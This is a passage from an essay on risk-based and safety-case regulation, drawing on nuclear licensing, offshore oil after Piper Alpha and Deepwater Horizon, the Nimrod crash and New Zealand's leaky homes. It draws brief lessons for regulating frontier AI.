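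Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the total was too high or too low. The team had probably underestimated shared causes of failure, but it had also given operators little credit for improvising, as they did at Browns Ferry. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could prove. The utilities' own research institute disagreed with the reviewers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the total was probably too high and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than 4.

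In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the public summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open after a routine disturbance, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified routine disturbances, small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding. Rasmussen's study had been useful for ranking hazards, even though nobody could rely on its estimate of the total risk.

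### The safety goals

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island urged the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly. In 1983 the NRC adopted provisional goals for a two-year trial, including a core melt frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. It ruled out using them in licensing decisions during the trial, so its staff could compare the goals with past decisions before any licence depended on them.

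The final goals of 1986 say that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby, and that their risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives support them:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
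- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Rasmussen's team had estimated an American's yearly chance of dying in any accident at about 1 in 1,600. By that estimate, the first objective allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.6 million.

Checking such a number requires modeling the reactor, the weather and the evacuation. In 1990 the NRC therefore endorsed a simpler benchmark, a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Core damage comes earlier in an accident than deaths do, so engineers need fewer assumptions to estimate its frequency.

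The NRC also tried to limit the chance of a "large release" of radiation to 1 in a million per reactor-year, but it proposed that number before defining the term. Its staff eventually found that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and in 1993 the NRC stopped trying to define "large release".

The 1986 policy told staff to use mean estimates. This sounds like a technicality, but it makes uncertainty count against a plant. Risk analysts often assume that the logarithm of a frequency follows a bell curve. If the upper bound of a 90% range is $F$ times the median, then

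$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln F}{1.645}$$

With a median of 1 in 20,000, the mean is about 1 in 12,000 if $F = 5$ and about 1 in 3,800 if $F = 20$. An owner who narrows the range with better data can therefore lower the plant's official risk. But understating the uncertainty also understates the mean, so the incentive to collect better data works only if reviewers can catch ranges that are too narrow, as the Lewis group did.

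None of these numbers became a legal limit. In 1990 the Commission said risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

### A licence change under the 1998 guide

In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed. Risk estimates would complement the design rules, help remove unnecessary requirements and, where appropriate, support new ones.

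Three years later, Regulatory Guide 1.174 explained how a plant owner could use risk estimates to support a licence change. The current edition, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), keeps the original numerical bands.

| Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without requiring a figure for the plant's total |
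| 1 to 10 in a million | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 100 in a million |
| Above 10 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

A second set of bands, each ten times lower, covers large releases that happen early, before people nearby can escape.

Suppose that a plant has a core damage frequency of 40 in a million per year. Its owner may have one emergency generator out of service for repairs for 3 days a year and wants to raise this to 14. While the generator is out, the frequency is higher by 100 in a million per year. The 11 extra days therefore add

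$$100 \times \frac{11}{365} \approx 3 \text{ in a million per year}$$

This falls in the middle band, and the new total of 43 in a million is below 100 in a million, so the NRC would consider the request. If one in ten of the added meltdowns caused a large early release, the increase in such releases would be 0.3 in a million. That is also in the middle band, so the owner would have to show that the total for large early releases was below 10 in a million.

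The owner would still have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins, comply with existing rules or request an exemption, and monitor the effects of the change. If the true increase were four times the calculated one, it would be 12 in a million, which the NRC would not normally consider. The guide therefore treats the boundaries as approximate and calls for closer review near them. It also provides for tracking cumulative changes, since ten increases of 3 in a million would add up to 30 in a million.

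A 1997 draft would have barred any increase in risk at plants above the 100-in-a-million benchmark (NRC, 1997). The final guide allowed very small increases, but staff were to look for ways to reduce the risk at a plant whose total seemed considerably higher than the benchmark.

The NRC considered a more lenient policy that would have let owners drop any measure not needed for adequate protection. It rejected this policy because risk estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept appearing, even in a mature industry.

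### Data, standards and peer review

The 1998 guide came twenty-three years after the Reactor Safety Study, partly because the data took time to collect. Rasmussen's team had borrowed many failure rates from other industries, and its estimates of pipe failure rates spanned several orders of magnitude. As reactors accumulated operating time, engineers could count failures of nuclear pumps, valves and generators directly. The NRC also built a database of failures with shared causes.

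Peer review also improved. The NRC updated the Reactor Safety Study with an assessment of five plants, and in 1989 it formed a special committee to review the assessment because, it said, the results would influence its policy on severe accidents. From 1988, it also asked the operator of every plant to look for weaknesses in the plant.

Common methods for modeling risk came last. In 1998 the NRC had not yet endorsed any standard for risk models. It accepted peer review as evidence of a model's quality, but not as a full substitute for review by its own staff. It later endorsed an industry standard published in 2009, although standards for reactors that were shut down or at low power were still unfinished in 2018. Owners of newer plants must upgrade their risk models as the NRC endorses new standards, so the requirements for measuring risk also tighten over time.

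The NRC could start using risk models before the standards were ready because it first used them to judge small changes. An error in the estimate of earthquake risk, for example, affects a plant's total risk but may have little effect on the estimate of the risk added by a longer generator repair. A regulator of frontier AI could similarly use a risk model to compare two versions of a safeguard before using the model to certify that a system is safe.

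Critics thought that the NRC relied on the models too soon. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, pointed to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. In the first calculations, an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was only twice as likely. A revision that large suggests that much of the original gap came from the modelling, although differences in site and equipment can also affect risk.

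### Predicted and observed meltdowns

Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the Reactor Safety Study's estimate implies about one core melt. The observed number depends on how one counts. Three reactor cores melted at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and one at Three Mile Island.

| What to count | Number | Chance of at least that many if the expected number is one |
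|---|---|---|
| Reactors that melted | 5 | 0.4% |
| Accidents | 3 | 8% |
| Accidents, leaving out Chernobyl | 2 | 26% |

The estimate looks far too low when each reactor is counted separately, but the 0.4% calculation assumes that meltdowns are independent, and one tsunami caused all three at Fukushima by flooding the backup power. Defenders of the estimate can also exclude Chernobyl, because Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled designs. Critics can reply that the public was exposed to all five meltdowns, and add earlier accidents in which only part of the fuel melted, such as the one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

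The United States has had one large meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years of commercial operation. If the true rate were 1 per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by now would be about 22%, so the American record fits the estimate, but it also fits a rate several times higher. The world total of five melted reactors matches the number expected at a rate of 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range. Half a century of operation shows that the estimate was not wildly wrong, but not whether the true rate is above or below the benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

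### The regulatory ratchet

The cost of building American nuclear plants rose steeply in the 1970s. In his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option*, the physicist Bernard Cohen blamed much of the increase on "regulatory ratcheting". In his account, the NRC kept adding requirements and rarely removed any, so companies had to redesign or rebuild plants already under construction while paying high interest rates. He estimated that ratcheting had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation.

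Defenders of the regulator reply that accidents drove the changes. The Browns Ferry fire exposed weaknesses in fire protection, and Three Mile Island exposed weaknesses in control rooms and operator training. The NRC tightened its rules in all three areas.

The timing of the cost increases does not fully support either side. Costs were climbing well before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot explain most of the growth in the 1970s. But regulators were also learning about real hazards from the first large reactors. A 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, led by Philip Eash-Gates, found that indirect costs such as supervising labour accounted for more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Regulation may have caused some of that extra supervision, so the study only partly settles the dispute.

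Risk assessment did produce some of the stricter rules. Lewis and colleagues noted that automatically stopping certain pumps cut the calculated chance of one type of meltdown tenfold, but that many reactors lacked this feature. In 1984 the NRC required it at all reactors of the relevant type. In 1988, after risk studies had shown the danger of losing all normal and backup alternating-current power, the NRC required plants to be able to withstand such a blackout for a set time.

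### Limits on new demands

Under its backfit rule, the NRC must show that a new requirement for an existing plant would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. It does not have to show this for changes needed to provide adequate protection or to bring a plant into compliance. In 1987, the D.C. Circuit struck down an earlier version of the rule that could have let the NRC consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required.

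The safety goals are not regulations, but they influence these decisions. The NRC's guidelines treat a cut in core damage frequency of at least 100 in a million per year as clearly substantial. A plant with a total frequency of 40 in a million per year cannot achieve a cut that large. For any plant that already meets the benchmark, the NRC has to base its case on a smaller reduction or on qualitative evidence, which the rule allows.

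Loosening a requirement can therefore be easier than tightening it. The owner in the generator example could get approval for a change estimated to add 3 in a million to the plant's risk. If later research found that the increase was 12 in a million, the NRC might have to justify reversing the change as it would a new requirement.

The NRC drafted a way around this in *Risk-Informing Rules on Large Break Loss-of-Coolant Accidents*. The proposal would have relaxed requirements for very large pipe breaks, which engineers had come to consider extremely unlikely. If later estimates of pipe breaks undermined the basis for a change, the owner would have had to restore compliance, and the backfit rule would not have applied. The NRC later shelved the proposal, but its clause on restoring compliance is a useful model for any law that loosens an obligation based on a risk estimate.

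### The 2025 executive order and Part 53

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The order gave the agency 18 months to issue final rules and set an 18-month limit for deciding new reactor applications. It also directly addressed the complaint about ratcheting by requiring the NRC to set stringent thresholds for demanding design changes once construction has begun.

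One major rule, known as Part 53, was already under way. Most existing requirements assume a large reactor cooled by ordinary water, but many newer designs use other coolants or fuels. Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write a framework that would suit any technology, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). The NRC issued Part 53 on 25 March 2026 (NRC, 2026).

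Part 53 gives designers more freedom to use risk analysis when choosing safety measures. A technology-neutral rule cannot rely on core damage frequency alone, because the term means little for a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. Industry guidance for advanced reactors instead compares the frequency of each accident with its consequences, much as Farmer suggested in 1967.

The new framework took effect on 29 April and is optional, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. The NRC has also proposed letting applicants rely on earlier design approvals and tests by the energy and defence departments. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the older, more prescriptive rules remain available. Companies with familiar designs can therefore keep using the rules they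 know, while designers of new reactors can try to show by calculation that different measures are safe. Those designers have far less operating data than the owners of existing plants, so their calculations will depend more on assumptions.

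## Offshore oil: requiring operators to argue that they are safe

Nuclear regulators wrote detailed design rules first and brought in calculated risk decades later. In 1992 Britain went further with offshore oil by requiring every operator to write a safety case, a structured argument that its platform was acceptably safe. A platform could not operate unless the regulator accepted its safety case. The safety case is the most demanding kind of process-based rule, and some AI developers' safety frameworks now use the term.

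### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea removed a pump's safety valve and loosely capped the pipe. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. According to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*, the leaking gas exploded at about 9.55 pm, and further explosions followed as pipelines from neighbouring platforms burst. Within two hours 167 people had died, many of them from smoke in the accommodation block, where they had gathered to wait for helicopters. Sixty-one people survived, some by jumping 175 feet into the sea.

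The platform had much of the equipment that the rules required. But the crew had switched the fire pumps to manual control to protect divers near the water intakes, and nobody could reach the pumps after the explosion. The fire walls could not withstand a blast. A government inspector had visited the month before and missed how badly the system for handing over maintenance work was running. Consultants had warned the operator, Occidental, that a fire fed by a gas pipeline could destroy the platform's structure within minutes, but no rule required Occidental to act on the warning.

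Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. His report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government immediately accepted them all, according to Barrell (1992). Cullen criticised the Department of Energy's inspectors as well as Occidental. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that responsibility for offshore safety would move from the department to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land. The government told Parliament that the operator would keep the main responsibility for safety and write a safety case, which the regulator would continuously review (Hansard, 1990).

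Operators of British nuclear sites already wrote safety cases, and operators of large chemical plants had written similar reports since the mid-1980s. Norway had moved offshore operators to a comparable system after the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed workers, capsized in 1980, killing 123 people.

### From hazards to acceptance

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* took effect on 31 May 1993, and operators of existing platforms had until November 1995 to get their cases accepted. By 1995 operators had submitted about 250 safety cases, according to Brighton (1995).

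An operator starts by listing everything that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak, a blowout, a ship collision or a helicopter crash. It then estimates how likely each one is to kill a given worker in a year:

$$\text{individual risk} = \sum_i f_i \times d_i \times t$$

Here $f_i$ is how often accident $i$ happens per year, $d_i$ is the chance that it kills a given person on board, and $t$ is the share of the year the worker spends there. Suppose a serious gas fire happens once in 500 years and kills one in five of those on board, and the worker is offshore 40% of the time. The risk from gas fires is $0.002 \times 0.2 \times 0.4$, or 160 in a million per year. If all other hazards add 340 in a million, the total is 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000.

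HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for any worker, whatever it would cost to reduce. Below about 1 in a million, it generally requires no further action. The risk in the example falls between these limits, so the operator must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

The ceiling is a weak constraint. If all 200 workers on a platform faced a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, one of them would die every five years on average. In about five weeks, a worker at the ceiling would take on the 1 in 10,000 risk that is EPA's presumptive limit for a lifetime of exposure to air pollution. Workers, unlike a factory's neighbours, are paid for the risk, which may justify some difference. But with a ceiling this high, most of the pressure to improve has to come from the ALARP test.

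Next the operator describes its controls. About a third of Cullen's recommendations concerned evacuation, escape and rescue (Pape, 1992). The 1992 regulations reflected this by requiring each case to describe a temporary refuge, the routes to it, the means of leaving the platform, and how people inside could monitor the accident. According to Mansfield (1992), the central feature of an early safety case was a calculation of whether people could shelter from each hazard and then escape.

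The ALARP test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose an explosion that would kill 20 people has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, a new shut-off valve would halve that chance, and the platform will operate for another 20 years. The valve would prevent

$$20 \times 0.0005 \times 20 = 0.2 \text{ deaths}$$

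If the valve costs £600,000, that is £3 million per death prevented. In the 2000s HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, but offshore companies typically used about £6 million to allow for gross disproportion, so the operator would have to fit the valve. A £3 million blast wall with the same effect would cost £15 million per death prevented, so the operator could argue against building it.

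That argument depends on the estimated frequency of explosions. If they were three times as frequent as estimated, the wall would cost £5 million per death prevented, and the operator should build it. An error of that size is plausible. Brighton described major uncertainties in each step of an explosion estimate: how large the leak is, how the gas spreads, whether it ignites, how strong the blast is and what it damages. HSE therefore also expects operators to follow established good practice, and a calculation alone does not excuse them from it.

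According to the National Academies' 2018 report on high-hazard industries, HSE specialists then read the case, which often runs to several hundred pages, and ask for more detail or better justification. The operator pays for their time. It must also consult workers' safety representatives, though it need not accept their proposals. Once HSE accepts the case, the operator breaches the regulations if it fails to do what it promised there. It must review the case thoroughly at least every five years and submit significant changes to HSE.

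British regulators also kept some specific rules. HSE's guidance, for example, generally calls for enough enclosed lifeboat places for 150% of the people on board. An operator can comply by following the guidance, but must justify any other method. This gives smaller companies a ready-made way to comply and still lets others find a better one.

### The United States before and after Deepwater Horizon

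American offshore regulation consisted mostly of detailed technical rules. The regulator at the time, the Minerals Management Service, had concluded from accident investigations that these rules did not ensure good communication with contractors or systematic analysis of hazards. In 2006 it proposed making operators adopt safety management systems, but by 2010 it had not finished the rule.

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosions killed 11 of the 126 people aboard and critically injured at least 17, according to ISHN, a safety trade magazine. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. Federal rules did not require this test or explain how to interpret it.

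Six months later the government made safety management systems mandatory. Operators had to analyse hazards, write operating procedures, train staff, control changes and investigate incidents. Unlike a British safety case, the programme did not need the regulator's acceptance before work began. At first operators could audit themselves. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), created in 2011, found that many operators cared more about having the documents than using them, and bought standard programmes that did not fit their facilities. It then required outside auditors, but lacked the capacity to accredit them and left that to a centre run by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association.

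The National Academies' figures show how differently the two regulators worked.

| | United States (2016) | United Kingdom (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | More than 2,000 | About 320 |
| Regulator's staff | About 850, including 120 inspectors | About 125 in the offshore division |
| Typical inspection | A few hours, with a checklist | Two or three days, with a team of specialists |
| Notices issued | Nearly 2,400 | 35 |

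The number of notices is a poor guide to safety. British inspectors and investigators found more than 750 breaches in 2015 but settled most of them without a formal notice. American inspectors check for specific faults and write them up. Judging whether a company has found all its significant hazards takes different skills, and BSEE struggled to recruit engineers because the industry paid much more.

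The United States also responded with more prescriptive rules, including one that required the pressure test the Macondo crew had misread. *Industry, regulators should take 'system safety' approach to offshore drilling* (2011) reports that the national academies of science and engineering recommended a similar mixture of safety goals for the industry and mandatory oversight at critical points in drilling. That seems sensible, because there is little reason to let each company decide whether to perform a check that investigators know could have prevented a disaster.

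By 2023 the reforms had improved offshore risk management, but unevenly, according to World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking*. The National Academies found that BSEE had put wording similar to ALARP into its 2016 well control rule, but that its official guidance on management systems still did not mention the concept. They also found that offshore practices for preventing major accidents lagged behind those of other hazardous industries.

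### Evidence that the rules reduced harm

Britain has had no platform disaster as deadly as Piper Alpha in the 38 years since, but this is only weak evidence that requiring operators to argue that they are safe prevents such disasters. Even if they would have happened once every 20 years on average without the requirement, there would still have been about a 15% chance of none in 38 years.

Oil and gas leaks are common enough to count. HSE started a national database of them in 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, so there are no comparable figures from before the reform. It recorded 61 major and significant leaks in 2008–09 and 85 in 2009–10. The industry then set a target of halving all reported leaks in three years and nearly met it. This improvement suggests that many of the earlier leaks could have been avoided at reasonable cost, even though operators had already argued in accepted safety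 cases that their risks were as low as reasonably practicable.

Norway's regulator combines reports of gas leaks, fires and well problems into one index, weighted by how likely each is to lead to a major accident. By the time of the National Academies' report, the index implied that the risk of a major accident had fallen by about 50% in a decade. Norway had introduced its system some twenty years before that decade began, so adopting the system cannot by itself explain the fall. Any error in the weights would also make the index inaccurate.

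The best statistical evidence on process-based rules comes from pollution control on land. In the early 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) compared factories in those states with similar ones elsewhere. The data covered just over 31,000 plants, according to a progress report on the research, *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller). *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) reports that plants subject to the planning laws cut their toxic releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

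The National Academies cite Bennear's study, among others, as evidence that the gains from planning rules are hard to sustain, because companies solve the easy problems first and planning can then turn into paperwork. Part of the measured improvement may also be an artefact of the reporting rules. Factories have to report a chemical only if they use more than a threshold amount, so a small cut that takes a factory below the threshold removes all its releases of that chemical from the data. Stavins and Miller found that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. This does not invalidate Bennear's result, because factories in the comparison states also had thresholds, but a planning law gives factories an extra reason to stay below them.

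Coglianese and Nash conclude that such rules can help but are not reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection. Many participants at the conference they describe thought that the largest improvements required heavy investment, which firms would make only if a specific standard forced them to. Bennear could detect an effect because pounds of toxic chemicals are far easier to count than near-disasters. A similar effect could not be detected in an industry whose main danger is one rare catastrophe.

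### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case meant to find such dangers. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

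The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review. Its summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated writing the case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. People could make the same assumption about a frontier AI model that has caused no disaster.

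Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the format itself encourages confirmation bias. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it is not. Leveson would have them try to show that it is unsafe. The Nimrod case fits this account, but it does not show that another format would have done better. People who already believe an aircraft is safe can also fill in a list of hazards carelessly.

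Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod team misused them. Cullen later said that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Haddon-Cave also wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He proposed shorter "Risk Cases" written by the people who run the equipment, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. In a later statement, Haddon-Cave noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority (*Nimrod Review*, 2009).

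Defenders usually add that a safety case needs a competent regulator, workers who can speak up and someone independent to challenge it. The Ministry of Defence both operated and regulated the Nimrod, whereas HSE does not produce oil. But the ministry had also hired QinetiQ as an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without checking it properly. Reviewers therefore need an incentive to object as well as the authority to do so.

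British and Norwegian officials, companies and a union representative told the National Academies committee that trust among the three groups made their systems work. Such trust would be hard to copy in the United States, where the main offshore statute creates no special safety role for unions or workers, according to a legal scholar the National Academies quote. Even in Britain, outsiders can challenge little because accepted safety cases are confidential. Secrecy would do more harm in frontier AI, where many of the people who could find a flaw in a developer's argument work outside the company and the regulator.

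### Did the obligations tighten?

ALARP should tighten as engineers learn. If the price of the £3 million blast wall fell to £1 million, the wall would cost £5 million per death prevented, and the operator would have to build it even if no rule had changed. The operator would also have to build it if research showed that explosions were more frequent than assumed. HSE generally rejects "reverse ALARP", the argument that an operator may remove an existing safeguard because it no longer justifies its cost.

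But the test can also weaken as a platform nears the end of its life. If the platform with the £600,000 valve had only five years left instead of 20, the valve would prevent 0.05 deaths, at a cost of £12 million per death prevented, and the operator could refuse to fit it even though the crew's yearly risk would be the same. Tightening also depends on the operator noticing that a measure has become practicable and on HSE checking. The sharp fall in leaks after 2010 suggests that for years operators didn't consistently notice and HSE didn't consistently check.

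The fixed parts of the British system have changed little. The ceiling on individual risk is still 1 in 1,000. Operators originally had to resubmit their cases every three years, but in 2005 the government replaced this with the five-yearly review. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* implemented a European directive adopted after Deepwater Horizon and extended safety cases to cover major environmental damage. In the United States, BSEE relaxed parts of its 2016 well-control rule in 2019 and restored some of them in 2023.

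A safety case covers one installation, so a law that relies on safety cases also needs a duty to share near misses and a deadline for every operator to revise its case in response. In December 2009, a rig in British waters owned by Transocean, which also owned Deepwater Horizon, nearly had a blowout after its crew relied on a barrier that had passed a pressure test. Transocean prepared a presentation on the incident, but it never reached the crew of Deepwater Horizon, who misread their own pressure test four months later. Norway's index could also trigger stricter obligations, but its regulator uses it to spot trends, and no obligation tightens automatically when the risk stops falling.

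## New Zealand's building code: an outcome standard nobody could check

In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a code that stated goals, such as keeping rain out of walls. Builders could choose their own methods, much as British offshore operators can, but those operators have to persuade a specialist regulator that a platform is safe before they can run it. In New Zealand, hardly anyone checked whether the builders' methods worked. Tens of thousands of new homes then leaked, and many rotted.

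### The Building Act 1991

The building industry had complained about heavy-handed rules since the late 1970s. A 1986 review found that the rules were costly to follow and left builders little room for cheaper methods, according to political scientist Peter May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004). Parliament passed the Building Act in 1991, and the new code took effect in January 1993. Britain, Japan and Australia made similar changes at about the same time, as economist Brent Layton notes in *Regulating the Building Industry*.

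The code's rule on rain required roofs and exterior walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness, or damage to building elements". A builder could comply by following a published recipe, called an "acceptable solution", or could propose an "alternative solution". The council could approve an alternative if "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the building would meet the code.

In 2002 the Building Industry Authority, the agency that oversaw the code, asked three experts to find out why so many new homes leaked. The *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) found that councils had little to base their approvals on. The authority had published detailed criteria for checking the structure of an unconventional building, but it offered only nine lines, mostly a reference to a laboratory test, on checking whether the walls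 of a house would keep out rain. Inspectors therefore put more of their effort into structure, where they had something definite to check.

The Act also provided for official accreditation of new products, but by 2002 the authority had accredited only 11, and none was a wall cladding. Manufacturers found the process slow and expensive, and they could skip it because councils accepted a less formal "appraisal". The Building Research Association of New Zealand (BRANZ), the main appraiser, had appraised about 26 cladding systems, but Hunn and colleagues knew of no tests of whether these systems let in rain.

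The Act did not require anyone to inspect a house during construction. Inspectors rarely looked at a wall just before the cladding went on, when they could still see whether the builder had fitted flashings, the strips that direct water away from joints. Some councils judged staff by how many consents they issued and how quickly they inspected. Private certifiers could now compete with councils for the work, and councils had to accept the certifiers' certificates.

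### How the homes rotted

Older New Zealand houses leaked too, but they had several defences. Eaves kept rain off the walls, water that got past the cladding could drain or dry out, and preservative in the timber frame slowed rot. According to *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012), the industry removed these defences one at a time, for different reasons.

From the mid-1990s, many buyers wanted Mediterranean-style houses with smooth plastered walls, balconies and no eaves. Leaving out the eaves also let developers fit a bigger house on a small plot. Builders often fixed the cladding directly to the frame, with no cavity for water to drain through. In 1995 a revised timber standard let builders use kiln-dried framing without preservative.

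Rain got in through joints and around windows, especially where builders had relied on sealant instead of flashings. The water could not drain, so the frame stayed wet. Hunn and colleagues saw large sections of framing that had rotted within two years of construction. But the rot was inside the walls, so owners often noticed nothing for years.

People who did find rot had reasons to keep quiet. Owners worried about the value of their homes, and builders worried about lawsuits. Most disputes were settled out of court, many of them confidentially, so other builders and councils could not learn from them.

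New Zealand could have learned from other countries. Vancouver stopped most use of plaster-coated polystyrene cladding in January 1996, and North Carolina began requiring internal drainage behind it in 1997. The Building Industry Authority did not start its inquiry until February 2002.

### The bill and who paid it

The first official estimate of the cost was far too low. Layton considers a 2009 estimate by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers the most thorough. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* (Easton, 2010) reported that other estimates were up to three times as high.

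| Estimate | Homes needing repair | Cost (NZ$) |
|---|---|---|
| Hunn and colleagues, 2002 | 6,000–12,000 apartments from the previous decade | 120–240 million |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2009 | 22,000–89,000 homes built in 1992–2008, with a consensus figure of 42,000 | 11.3 billion for 42,000 homes |
| Highest figure reported by Easton, 2010 | 110,000 | 33 billion |

The 2002 estimate left out houses, but its larger error was probably setting the repair cost too low. It used NZ$20,000 per apartment, whereas the 2009 figures work out to about NZ$270,000 per home, including legal and other costs.

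Councils paid much of the bill. Under New Zealand law, everyone whose negligence contributed to a defect is jointly and severally liable, so if one party cannot pay, the others must cover its share. Suppose a repair costs $200,000, and a court finds the builder 60% responsible, the designer 20% and the council 20%. If the builder's and designer's companies no longer exist, the council must pay the full $200,000 instead of $40,000. Many builders and architects had traded through limited companies that no longer existed by the time owners sued.

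In March 2010 the Court of Appeal confirmed that councils owed homeowners a duty of care. The national government then offered to pay a quarter of the agreed repair cost, with the council paying another quarter, if the owner gave up the right to sue either of them. The owner had to pay the other half or recover it from someone else.

Layton argues that the reform may still have benefited the country. Converting the NZ$11.3 billion to 1991 prices and discounting future repairs at 8% a year reduces it to about $1.9 billion. After subtracting failures that would have happened anyway and making smaller adjustments, Layton puts the cost at about $1.4 billion. Builders put up about $77 billion of buildings between 1993 and 2005, so a productivity gain of 1.8% would have covered the cost. However, this calculation appears to discount the repairs but not the building work. Discounting both the same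 way raises the required gain to about 3.5%. Layton has no measurement of how much productivity rose.

### Flexibility without accountability

May concludes that New Zealand gave builders flexibility without making anyone sufficiently accountable for the results. May says officials could have checked new claddings properly but did not want to spend the money, because the reformers also wanted to shrink government and reduce the burden on builders. Many councils wanted to attract development, and developers could choose where to build and whether to use the council or a private certifier. May describes the result as a race to the bottom. Even in 2009, a government review found that many designers thought the builder was responsible for meeting the code, while many builders thought the council was.

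The evidence against private certifiers is mixed. May cites findings that they lacked training and that the authority had not vetted them adequately, but Hunn and colleagues heard much the same complaints about councils. Competition may have lowered standards at both, or perhaps neither knew how to judge a new cladding. Either problem could recur if private evaluators assess AI models.

Hunn and colleagues gave more weight to changes in the building trades. Developers increasingly relied on labour-only subcontractors, sometimes more than 50 on a large site, and often nobody took responsibility for how their work fitted together. Builders did not need a licence. The two main trade associations had about 3,700 member companies, while at least 16,000 other firms and individuals of unknown qualifications worked as builders.

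Companies that built large numbers of conventional houses to standard designs worked under the same code, and their houses generally did not have these leaks, which suggests that design mattered a great deal. The code allowed the leaks rather than causing them, because it let builders use untried designs on a large scale before anyone knew whether they worked.

The 1995 change that allowed untreated timber loosened a prescriptive rule, the timber standard's list of materials builders could use. The code's goals were therefore not responsible for the untreated timber either. Untreated timber made leaks much more destructive, though it did not cause them.

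An opinion article in Building Today, a trade magazine, defends the code by arguing that no leaky building complied with it. This is more or less true by definition, since the code required walls to keep damaging water out. But a rule offers little protection if builders can put up tens of thousands of homes that violate it before anyone notices.

May thinks that some homes would still have leaked under the old prescriptive rules, but that officials would very likely have dealt with the problem before it became a crisis. Vancouver's experience makes this look optimistic. Canada's rules were more prescriptive than New Zealand's, yet more than half of the 800 low-rise apartment complexes built in Vancouver between 1980 and 1995 leaked, affecting an estimated 50,000 homes. Prescription helped mainly after the leaks were discovered, because officials had a specific rule to change.

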